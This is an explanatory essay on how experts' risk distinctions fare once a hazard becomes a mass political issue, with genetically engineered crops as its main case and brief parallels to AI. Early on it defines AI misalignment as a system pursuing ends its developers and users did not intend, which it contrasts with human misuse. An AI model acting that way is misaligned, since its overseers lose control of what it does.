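# What happens to technical risk distinctions when a hazard becomes a mass political issue

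## What is a technical risk distinction, and how can one tell that it has been lost?

A technical risk distinction is a line that experts draw between hazards because they differ in cause, severity or remedy. Genetically engineered crops are an example. Some carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain insects. Others carry a gene that lets them survive a weedkiller, often glyphosate, a main component of Roundup, so that a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Both kinds can fail because pests evolve resistance, but the pests are insects in the first case and weeds in the second, so farmers have to respond differently.

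The worry with Bt crops is that insects will become resistant to the toxin the plants make. The plants produce it in most of their tissues all season, and some pests eat almost nothing but corn or cotton, so the few insects that can tolerate the toxin survive to breed. *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the agency's main remedy, a refuge of ordinary corn close enough that susceptible insects living there mate with the resistant survivors and dilute the resistance genes. Corn with a single toxin against moth larvae needs a 20 percent refuge in the Corn Belt but 50 percent in cotton regions, where one of the pests feeds on both crops and can encounter the toxin in each during a single season. Corn with two or more toxins against the same pest needs only 5 percent in the Corn Belt and 20 percent in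 cotton regions. Seed companies must also monitor pest populations every year, and growers who neglect the refuge two years in a row can lose access to the seed.

None of this helps against weeds, because planting corn without the Bt gene does not change which weeds survive spraying. In *Genetically engineered crops benefit many farmers, but the technology needs proper management*, the National Research Council (2010) warned that glyphosate-resistant crops could develop more weed problems as weeds also evolved resistance, and urged farmers to add other proven methods of weed control. Switching weedkillers, however, does not affect corn borers. A regulator who treated the two crops as one hazard would have to choose one remedy and neglect the other problem, or require both remedies everywhere and make farmers pay for one they did not need.

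Most technical risk distinctions get little notice outside the field that uses them. That changes when a hazard becomes a mass political issue, as genetically modified crops, nuclear waste, vaccines and the link between climate change and extreme weather all did, and artificial intelligence did in the United States in 2026. In AI, the distinction at stake is between misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Specialists dispute exactly where misalignment begins, but the distinction clearly matters in practice, because keeping a system away from people with bad intentions does little to prevent harm from misalignment.

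### Hazard, risk and salience

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a risk takes in how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. One common way to put a number on risk, which Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, give among several, multiplies three things:

expected damage = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

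The formula helps explain why experts divide hazards up, since different remedies affect different terms in it. A refuge lowers the chance that resistant insects appear. Once they have appeared, the EPA's remedial plans try to limit exposure by containing them, either with other insecticides or by withdrawing the affected crop from the area.

Experts' vocabulary is less settled than the formula suggests. In a 1996 speech that opens *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled that the young Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk", which gave up after four years. The society's later glossary gives seven definitions and describes agreement on a single set of terms as unrealistic. HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard* defines risk in epidemiology as a probability, regardless of the size of the harm. Aven and colleagues also record an older distinction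 similar to the one between AI misuse and misalignment: security concerns intentional acts by intelligent actors, while some specialists reserve "safety" for events that nobody intended. The match is imperfect, because a misaligned AI might itself count as an intelligent actor.

Salience is how much attention the public, the press and politicians give an issue at a given time. Pollsters usually estimate it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that this question mixes up how much an issue matters to people with how badly things are going. In the simplest version of his model, a voter gives each issue a weight *b*, wants an outcome *S* and sees an actual outcome *Q*. The issue is an important problem to the degree *b* × |*S* − *Q*|, and the voter names only the issue with the largest product.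 Suppose a voter gives nuclear waste a weight of 0.3 and the economy 0.2, and the gap between the outcome she wants and the one she sees is 2 on waste and 1 on the economy. The products are 0.6 and 0.2, so she names waste. If a recession widens the economic gap to 4, that product rises to 0.8 and she names the economy, although waste matters to her as much as before. Consistent with this, Wlezien found in American data from 1973 to 2000 that mentions of the economy rose when leading economic indicators worsened.

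Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, acknowledges that no better measure has won general acceptance. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) calls the concept of salience underspecified and at times contradictory. Polls of this sort can show only roughly when a hazard became a mass political issue.

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of one party's supporters who hold a view and the share of the other's who do. If 60 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans want a crop off the market, the gap is 25 points. A hazard can be highly salient without a wide partisan gap, because both parties' supporters may be equally alarmed.

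### Polarization and sorting

Political scientists distinguish polarization from sorting, which everyday talk often confuses. Polarization means that views move apart, while sorting means that they line up with party, whether or not anyone's views become more extreme. Fiorina's Hoover Institution essay *The Political Parties Have Sorted* illustrates the difference with an imaginary electorate of 300 people.

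| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Polarization without sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Sorting without polarization | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |

Polarization without sorting empties the middle, but the same 30 percent of each party's members still form its dissenting wing. When sorting happens alone, the country has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before, so a poll that published only national totals would not show it.

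American opinion on abortion roughly followed that pattern. Over about four decades of the General Social Survey, the average respondent favoured legal abortion in about four of six listed circumstances, and that average changed little. Democrats and Republicans nevertheless began to diverge after 1992, nearly two decades after *Roe v. Wade*, while party convention delegates had begun to diverge before that ruling. Fiorina concludes that the political class sorts first and the attentive public follows. One would expect this order if voters rely on elite cues (signals from prominent figures about what people like them think) or on cultural cognition (judging evidence about risk so that it fits the views of one's group).

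Fiorina also held that the public as a whole had not polarized, a claim that now looks wrong. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) tracked American opinion from 1988 to 2024 by using an algorithm to group people with similar answers. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the work, the left and right clusters stayed the same size, but the distance between them grew.

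Sorting, in which people's views line up with their party, threatens a risk distinction more than extreme views do. Two people with extreme and opposed views on farming can still agree that insect-resistant and weedkiller-tolerant crops raise different problems. After sorting, a voter can answer any question about either crop by knowing which party favours it, and no longer needs the experts' distinction between them.

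### Where to look, and what loss would look like

A distinction can disappear from public opinion, law or expert practice and still survive in one of the others. US law separates insect-resistant Bt crops from herbicide-resistant ones. EPA's *Overview of Plant Incorporated Protectants* explains that the agency regulates the Bt protein and the genetic material needed to produce it as a pesticide, but not the plant itself. A plant that only survives a weedkiller makes no pesticide, so this regulation does not cover it. Experts also distinguish between the two crops. For example, the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reviews their effects separately.

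The public may never have drawn much of a distinction. Kahan, in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, cites research in which fewer than half of Americans realised that genetically modified food was already on sale. People who do not know that a product is on sale can hardly lose a distinction between two versions of it, so any claim of loss needs evidence of what people thought earlier.

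A distinction can be lost through merging or re-sorting. Merging means treating two expert categories as one, in speech, opinion or law. Re-sorting means dividing cases by a different criterion from the experts', such as which party backs them. A legislature would merge the two crops if it put the same duties on both for the same stated reason, and it would re-sort them if the strictness of the rules came to depend on which party's voters grew the crop. Among experts, merging might mean using a single test for both hazards, and re-sorting might mean a research budget that followed the party in power.

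The table below gives invented results from a survey of equal numbers of supporters of two parties, X and Y. Each cell shows the percentage who say that crop A (insect-resistant) or crop B (weedkiller-tolerant) needs strict government control.

| Pattern | X on A | X on B | Y on A | Y on B | A minus B, all respondents | X minus Y on A | X minus Y on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction intact | 70 | 30 | 66 | 26 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
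| Intact, with a partisan gap | 85 | 45 | 55 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Merged | 61 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Re-sorted, one party against both crops | 80 | 76 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 56 | 56 |
| Re-sorted, each party against one crop | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 50 | −50 |

Knowing which crop the question concerns shifts the expected answer by 40 points where the distinction is intact, but by only 2 where respondents have merged the crops. In the re-sorted electorate, where one party opposes both crops, party shifts the answer by 56 points and crop by only 4, so party has become a much better predictor than crop. These voters have also merged the crops, and the two kinds of loss could often occur together. A partisan gap alone does not show that either loss has occurred, because supporters of the two parties can differ by 30 points and still see the same 40-point difference between the crops.

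The last pattern is the easiest to misread. Each party's supporters distinguish between the crops, but not on the experts' grounds. When the parties are pooled, half the respondents want strict control of A and half want it of B, which looks like perfect merging. The distinction can be detected only by breaking the results down by party.

Matching totals can also mislead because they don't show whether the same people gave both answers. Suppose 60 percent want strict control of each of two crops. If respondents have merged the two, about 60 percent say yes to both and 40 percent say no to both. If they judge each crop independently, only 36 percent say yes to both and 16 percent say no to both, which leaves 48 percent who treat the crops differently. The correlation between each person's two answers would help separate these cases, but even a high correlation may come from people who weighed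 both hazards and found them equally worrying. Asking people which remedy suits which crop would test more directly whether they distinguish the hazards than asking how worried they are.

Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, distinguish issue partisanship, the correlation between an attitude and party, from issue alignment, the correlation between one attitude and another. In American surveys from 1972 to 2004, they found a substantial rise in issue partisanship but little evidence of issue alignment. Later research points to more of both. Austin Kozlowski, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, found with James Murphy that people's issue positions increasingly line up with each other as well as with their party. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*,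 argue that the partisans who polarized did so across whole policy domains, not one issue at a time. If they are right, voters today already hold their opinions in bundles when a hazard enters politics, and re-sorting might take much less time than it did on abortion.

### The problem of case selection

Genetically modified crops, nuclear waste, vaccines and climate attribution come to mind as examples because people fought over them, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had noticed that all five grew fast while their governments held down organised labour, and many concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 across a much wider set of developing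 countries, including slow-growing ones. In that set the relationship disappeared, with repression accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in growth and the slope slightly negative.

Kahan similarly complains that research on public disputes over science ignores what he calls the denominator, which includes the many risks that don't divide the public. In a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans, he compared perceptions of nine risks with political outlook. For three of them, the correlation ran from −0.50 to −0.65, meaning that people further to the right saw much less danger. For the other six, it was practically zero, between −0.11 and 0.04. Americans do not split by party over artificial sweeteners or the magnetic fields of power lines, and Kahan thinks such uncontested cases outnumber the contested ones by orders of magnitude.

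Four contested cases therefore cannot show how often controversy destroys a distinction. That would require a full list of hazards that drew mass attention, including those where the experts' categories survived and nobody had reason to write about them. The cases are better suited to comparison with one another. Geddes accepts that a sample chosen by its outcome can still explain differences among its own members, and Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias are often about what the outcome is and what the right frame of comparison should be. All four cases involve controversy, but the fate of the experts' distinction may differ between cases, or between law and opinion within a single case. One can ask what sets the distinctions that survived apart from those that were lost, though with only four cases any pattern could be due to chance.

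Some distinctions were also becoming less clear before politicians took any interest in them. The National Academies' announcement of its crop study, *Genetically engineered crops* (2016), reported that new techniques were blurring the once clear distinction between genetic engineering and conventional breeding. A regulator who later stopped using that distinction might have been responding to the change in biology rather than to voters. To blame politics for the loss of a distinction, one has to show that experts agreed on it beforehand and still had a use for it. If they already disagreed, politicians may only have joined an existing dispute.

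## By what mechanisms does political attention change how people divide up risks?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which political attention could blur experts' risk categories. Some could affect any hazard that gets enough coverage, while others require parties or interest groups with opposed aims. Even if the categories blur while a hazard is in the news, the timing alone does not show that politics was the cause. Most of the evidence concerns how much people worry about a single hazard, or whether they believe it is real, so applying it to distinctions between hazards requires further inference.

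### Losing detail along the way

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, but it devastated the utility that owned the plant and brought the whole industry stricter regulation and more public opposition. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why apparently minor events can have such large effects. It treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, the media, campaign groups and friends. Each station takes in only part of the signal, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends on a new version. People then act on what they have heard, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and other people react to those actions. The process can also weaken a signal, as with smoking and indoor radon, which worried the public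 less in the 1980s than the evidence warranted.

An agency can leave out details of a risk before politicians and journalists hear about it. In 1984 the EPA was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain and that leaded petrol also released into the air. The agency knew that petrol was a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was alarmed about their contamination. Politicians and journalists therefore heard from the start about cancer from food and water, but not from air.

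Experts also leave parts of their arguments unstated when they talk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. By their count, speakers left out about 40 percent of the definitions their arguments relied on, compared with 9 percent of the factual claims. A listener could easily repeat a guest's conclusion about AI risk without knowing what the guest meant by it.

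The most direct tests of amplification pass a message along a chain of people. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe one in which Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues used chains of ten people and a message about the benefits and harms of a disputed antibacterial agent. The message became shorter and less accurate as it travelled, but people's sense of how dangerous the chemical was survived better than the details did. Jagiello and Hills started their own chains with balanced information and found that messages contained more negative statements the further they went, especially on the topic that people dreaded more. Showing participants the original information again did not correct the bias.

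Outside a laboratory, people have more than one source. A report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), found that the public combines media coverage with personal experience and local knowledge, and that the amplification framework does not adequately explain the effects of many competing media. Someone who hears a garbled story from a neighbour can look for a better one, so a whole population probably loses less detail than these chains do.

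### Hazards that feel alike

In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but Kasperson and colleagues report that worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless of who had made it. Shoppers who could not tell which cheese was safe had some reason to avoid all of it. People also seem to generalize in this way between hazards that have far less in common.

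The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the amplification paper, studied which hazards people see as similar. His 1987 article "Perception of Risk" drew on surveys in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how familiar, voluntary and controllable they were. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such patterns, reduced them to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unfamiliarity if they seemed new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. In one exercise, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

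These qualities affect what people infer from an accident. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. They may then suspect the same of other technologies that seem new and uncontrollable. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that Three Mile Island may have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, although a stuck valve in a reactor does not make genetic engineering more dangerous. They did not measure this effect.

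Feelings can also lead people to separate hazards that experts would group together. Indoor radon and nuclear waste both expose people to radiation, but radon seeps into ordinary homes from the ground and few people dread it. But Slovic's two dimensions come from average ratings, so they cannot explain why one half of a country might fear a hazard that the other half ignores.

### Taking cues from politicians

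Elite cues are one explanation. Politicians take a position, the media report it, and voters who follow the news adopt it, or reject it if it came from the opposing party. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these cues as a shortcut for people who find a subject too technical to judge themselves, and who may pay little attention to whether the cue is accurate.

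Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested the influence of cues from political elites by comparing two subjects on which scientists agree and many American conservatives do not. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also the only country in the comparison where interest in politics significantly predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A national survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, while growing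 agreement in Congress about evolution would make no difference. Elite cues therefore seem to have much less influence on beliefs that people acquire outside politics, such as from religion.

Voters may react even more strongly to opposing politicians. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism, annual from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They compared these with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party elites, especially Democratic ones. Because other events could have influenced both, they also tested the effect of cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They concluded that Republicans had become more sceptical in a backlash against Democratic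 politicians. Mechanical Turk workers are not typical voters, and a survey experiment captures only immediate reactions, but the experiment and the polls have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

This is awkward for experts who want politicians to take up a distinction, because a politician who explains it correctly may still turn the other party's voters against it. Politicians who speak against their own party's interest may be the most helpful messengers. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* reports a survey experiment in which corrections persuaded people most when they came from Republicans doing this.

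### Cultural cognition

Cultural cognition could divide people even without instructions from a party. Kahan and his co-authors place people on two scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, so they tend to resist evidence that would justify restricting either, while egalitarian communitarians already suspect industry of causing harm and find such evidence easy to accept. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, argue that this makes sense for each individual, because one person's opinion will not affect the climate but may lose them friends. That could happen to an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about the climate, or to an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax.

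Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested in 2011 whether such values influence whom people accept as an expert. They described a scientist with elite credentials and varied the position he took. When he said the evidence on climate change was unsettled, egalitarian participants were over 50 percentage points less likely than individualistic ones to consider him an expert. The pattern reversed when he called climate change an established risk. They found similar results for nuclear waste disposal and for laws that let people carry concealed guns. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises academic research for reporters, 78 percent of egalitarian communitarians in the study thought most expert scientists agreed that global warming was happening, while 81 percent of hierarchical individualists thought scientists were divided or mostly disagreed. If people count only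 scientists they agree with as experts, telling them that experts agree on a distinction may not persuade them to use it.

The 2012 study asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and tested their scientific knowledge and their ability to reason with numbers. Higher test scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians, whose average rating was 7.4 (a correlation of 0.08), and slightly less among hierarchical individualists, whose average was 3.15 (−0.12). The gap was widest among the people best equipped to understand the evidence, and the same was true for nuclear power. Graphs by Tesler in The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) show a similar pattern for education. But test scores account for less than 2 percent of the variation in concern within either group, and most of the gap between the groups is unrelated to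 them.

Replication has further weakened the claim about numeracy. In a later experiment, Kahan and others showed people the same table of numbers, presented as data about either a skin cream or a gun ban, and reported that numerate people were especially likely to reach the answer that suited their politics. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale in 2021. People still favoured answers that suited their politics, but numeracy did not reliably strengthen this tendency, and did so only at its highest levels.

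Measurement is another weak point. One item on the individualism scale is about whether government should limit people's choices for the good of society, and one on the hierarchy scale is about whether inequality needs dramatic reduction. Answers to both are close to political opinions, so using them to explain other political opinions risks circularity. Kahan and his co-authors reply that the two cultural groups differed over climate risk by more than political outlook alone would predict, even though the average member of each identified as an independent who only leaned towards a party. This shows that the scales measure something beyond political outlook, but it doesn't establish that they measure culture.

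People's answers are also hard to interpret. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) cites a survey in which 72 percent of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36 percent believed it themselves. Kahan, quoted in Roll Call's *Climate Skeptics Aren't Ignorant, They're Partisan* (2015), says that stated belief in global warming expresses identity and does not measure knowledge. The 72 percent figure fits poorly with the 2011 finding that most hierarchical individualists saw scientists as divided, though the two surveys grouped people differently and asked different questions.

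### Motive or trust?

A rival account holds that people want the truth but trust different sources. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, set it out using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of new information. In a simple version, the new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = (*w* × old belief + *v* × new information) / (*w* + *v*)

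Here *w* is a person's confidence in the old belief and *v* is confidence in the source. Suppose two people rate a risk at 4 out of 10 and then read a scientific report that puts it at 8. One trusts the report as much as her own judgement and moves to 6. The other gives the report a ninth as much weight as her own judgement and moves to 4.4. They now disagree, even though they began with the same rating and both tried to be accurate.

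In motivated reasoning, by contrast, *v* depends on whether the information agrees with what the person already believes. Surveys rarely show which process is at work, because people tend to trust sources that share their views. A panel study of over 1,000 Americans in 2008 and 2011, summarised by Common Dreams (2013), fits the trust account well. Its results suggested that conservative media reduced trust in scientists, which reduced belief in global warming. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman (*Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus*), a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused warming among most partisans but not among knowledgeable Republicans. This result is harder to interpret, because those Republicans may have disliked the conclusion or simply distrusted climate scientists.

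Defenders of cultural cognition can answer that trust was always part of their theory. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) treated the credibility of like-minded sources as one of its two mechanisms. It is still disputed whether people trust a source because they want its conclusion. The 2011 experiment seems to show that they do, since the scientist's credentials stayed the same while his standing changed. But someone who honestly considers a question settled has reason to doubt an expert who disagrees, just as most patients would doubt a doctor who said smoking was harmless. The answer matters a great deal for communicators, who would need to make the conclusion less threatening if people do trust sources for this reason, and to find trusted messengers if they don't. It matters less for predicting what happens to a distinction, because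 groups divide over the same evidence under either account.

### Names

A hazard's name can affect how far the parties disagree about it. In an experiment with 2,267 Americans, published in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked some people whether "global warming" was real and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44.0 percent said global warming was real and 60.2 percent said climate change was. Democrats gave nearly the same answer to both, 86.9 and 86.4 percent, so the partisan gap shrank from 42.9 points to 26.2. In another American experiment published that year, Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick asked how serious the problem was. They found no difference overall, but Republicans thought climate change sounded more serious and Democrats thought global warming did. The wording therefore appears to affect Republicans on both questions, but Democrats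 only when they are asked about seriousness.

People also choose between the names. Bayes and colleagues cite research on web searches in which people in largely Democratic regions of the United States favoured "climate change" and people in largely Republican ones favoured "global warming". If different names for the same hazard can attract different groups, giving two hazards one name could plausibly lead people to treat them as the same. None of these experiments tested this, because both labels referred to much the same thing.

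### Stakes

Once a category determines who pays for something or what the law bans, people who care little about the science have a reason to care what it includes. Some will want it to include their own cause. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* describes how groups that already wanted to save tropical forests, conserve energy or slow population growth could join forces around global warming, because each cause offered a way to reduce emissions. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said openly that energy conservation should "try to ride the global warming issue" and would be right even if the theory was wrong. Conservative think tanks disputed that global warming was a problem, and gained influence when Republicans took control of Congress after the 1994 elections.

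Opposition to regulation does not always turn a party against environmentalism. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* dates the Republican turn against environmentalism to after 1990, a decade after Ronald Reagan brought small-government ideas to the White House, and notes that Britain's Conservatives continued to support environmentalism. However, an experiment suggests that people's belief in a problem can depend on the proposed solution. In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported that 55 percent of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when the proposed solution relied on the free market, but only 22 percent did when it relied on regulation. Democrats' answers did not change.

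Researchers who study risk can also have sponsors with a stake in their findings. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped fund the 1988 amplification paper, which argued that conventional analysis underestimates harm by ignoring social and economic effects. That conclusion was clearly useful to Nevada, which faced a possible waste repository, although this does not make it wrong.

### Merging or re-sorting?

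Amplification and dread should mainly cause people to merge risks. As information about two hazards spreads, people pass on the alarm common to both without the details that distinguish them. Neither mechanism depends on political parties, so supporters of both parties could end up equally worried about both hazards and see little difference between them.

Party cues and cultural cognition should mainly cause re-sorting. They should also cause merging where one party campaigns against two hazards and the other defends both, because voters then hear little about how the hazards differ.

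The effects of names and financial stakes could vary. A shared name encourages people to merge risks, while rival names give each party one to adopt. A company that would have to pay under a broad category has a reason to defend a narrow one, so financial stakes can sometimes protect a distinction that only specialists cared about before. Financial stakes lead to re-sorting when those who would pay and those who would benefit support different parties.

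Comparing people who follow an issue closely with people who do not would help distinguish these explanations. If a distinction has faded only because details were lost, people who follow the issue closely should still draw it more clearly than others. Consistent with this, Jagiello and Hills found that knowledge of a topic reduced the bias in their chains. If party cues or cultural cognition are responsible, the people who follow the issue closely should instead show the widest partisan gap, as they did on climate change.

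## How did "GMO" become one category, and what did it take to divide it again?

The term "genetically modified organism" (GMO) groups crops by how people made them. Experts who assess a crop's risks rely mostly on other distinctions, several of which put some GMOs in the same category as non-GMO crops.

A trait is what a plant can do, and a technique is how people gave the plant that trait. Clearfield crops tolerate imidazolinones, a family of weedkillers. Breeders developed them by selecting mutant plants, in some cases after treating seeds with a chemical that causes mutations. Roundup Ready crops tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate because Monsanto inserted a gene from a bacterium. Both can leave a farmer with resistant weeds, but in the European Union only the Roundup Ready crops have faced GMO rules.

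Biologists also distinguish transgenic plants from plants with small edits to their own DNA. Transgenic plants carry genes from species they could not cross with. An editing tool such as CRISPR may delete or swap only a few nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), and ordinary breeding could sometimes have produced the same change.

Food safety and ecological effects can also be separate concerns. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut protein after tests showed that people with nut allergies would react to it, a problem unrelated to how the plant behaved in a field. Nobody eats the glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass that the Scotts company developed for golf courses, but in 2004 EPA scientists reported that its pollen had fertilised grasses up to 21 kilometres from the test fields.

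Regulators have sometimes approved a crop for animal feed but not for human food, reasoning that a possible allergen matters less if only livestock eat it.

### Product and process

Product-based regulation covers crops because of their properties, while process-based regulation covers them because of how they were made. The United States chose the product-based approach, at least in principle. The White House's 1986 Coordinated Framework divided the work among three agencies under existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, and Congress passed no special law for genetic engineering.

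In practice, how a plant was engineered still mattered. The Department of Agriculture relied on its powers over plant pests, so its authority could depend on whether a developer had used DNA from a pest, such as the soil bacterium often used to carry genes into plants. The department regulated Scotts' bentgrass on these grounds. In 2011 it decided it had no authority over the company's Kentucky bluegrass, which tolerated the same weedkiller but contained no pest DNA.

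The European Community chose to regulate by process, so the technique used to make a plant determined whether officials assessed it. A 1990 directive defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. Anyone who wanted to release one needed an environmental risk assessment and official consent. Traits still counted, because officials assessed each GMO individually. The directive exempted plants made by mutagenesis, which uses radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

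This legal category came before the mass controversy. Activists and Green politicians had already made genetic engineering contentious in Denmark and West Germany, but most European shoppers first encountered it after 1996, when American Roundup Ready soybeans arrived. That same year, the British government acknowledged a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness. Campaigners opposed and supermarkets withdrew GMOs as a class. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2003 it adopted labelling and tracing rules for all of them. In Europe, politics gave campaigners and retailers reasons to defend the merged category, but does not seem to have created it.

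In 2016 the US Congress adopted a similar category for labels, requiring food companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, which it defined by laboratory technique. The definition excluded changes that conventional breeding could have produced. The EU added this exception to its own law ten years later.

### StarLink

StarLink was a Bt maize from Aventis CropScience. Its insecticidal protein, Cry9C, broke down more slowly in heat and stomach acid than other Bt proteins, a property it shared with some food allergens. In 1998 the EPA therefore approved the maize for animal feed and industrial use only. Growers had to leave a 660-foot buffer around it and keep the harvest out of the food supply.

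In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in Taco Bell taco shells from a supermarket. Kraft, which sold the shells, recalled them within days, and companies eventually recalled some 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 percent of US maize land, but maize pollen blows between fields, grain stores pool the harvests of many farms, and some growers said nobody had told them about the restrictions. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith later estimated that the episode lowered US maize prices by about 7 percent for at least a year.

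The evidence of harm to health was weak. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified 28 people whose symptoms after eating maize products were consistent with an allergic reaction. Seventeen of them gave usable blood samples, and none had antibodies to Cry9C. This result was reassuring but not conclusive, because the test was new and nobody had a sample from a person with a known Cry9C allergy to check it against.

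Aventis gave up its registration, and the EPA announced in 2001 that it would no longer approve a biotech crop for feed alone. The distinction between feed and food had made sense toxicologically, but farms and grain stores could not keep the two apart. Although campaigners forced the issue, regulators merged the categories themselves and had a sound practical reason to do so, because a distinction that experts can draw may be useless if the people handling the product cannot act on it.

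### The court and the committee

By 2016 many scientists wanted to stop basing regulation on technique. The National Academies' review of genetically engineered crops that year recommended that regulators decide whether to test a new variety based on how novel its traits were, what harm they might do and how many people or ecosystems would be exposed to them, rather than how it was bred. The committee also judged food safety and ecological effects separately. It found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food, but called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

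European law moved in the opposite direction. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups had gone to court over weedkiller-tolerant crops that breeders had made by mutagenesis. They were worried about the trait, but the court had to rule on the technique, because an exemption for mutagenesis kept these crops outside GMO law. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record. Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the 2001 GMO directive was adopted fell under the full rules. Those rules therefore covered a plant with one chosen mutation, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation could stay exempt.

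The judges were interpreting the directive, not deciding which plant was more dangerous, but their ruling gave governments a reason to reconsider the law. In 2019 national ministers asked the European Commission to study the problem, and in 2021 it concluded that GMO law was unfit for some of the newer techniques. One difficulty was enforcement, because if an edit and a natural mutation leave identical DNA, inspectors cannot use a laboratory test to determine which plant is the GMO.

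### Two categories of edited plant

The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. National governments narrowly approved the final version on 21 April 2026. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, reported that 18 of the 27 states voted in favour, representing 66.59 percent of the EU's population, just above the required 65 percent. The European Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June. The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

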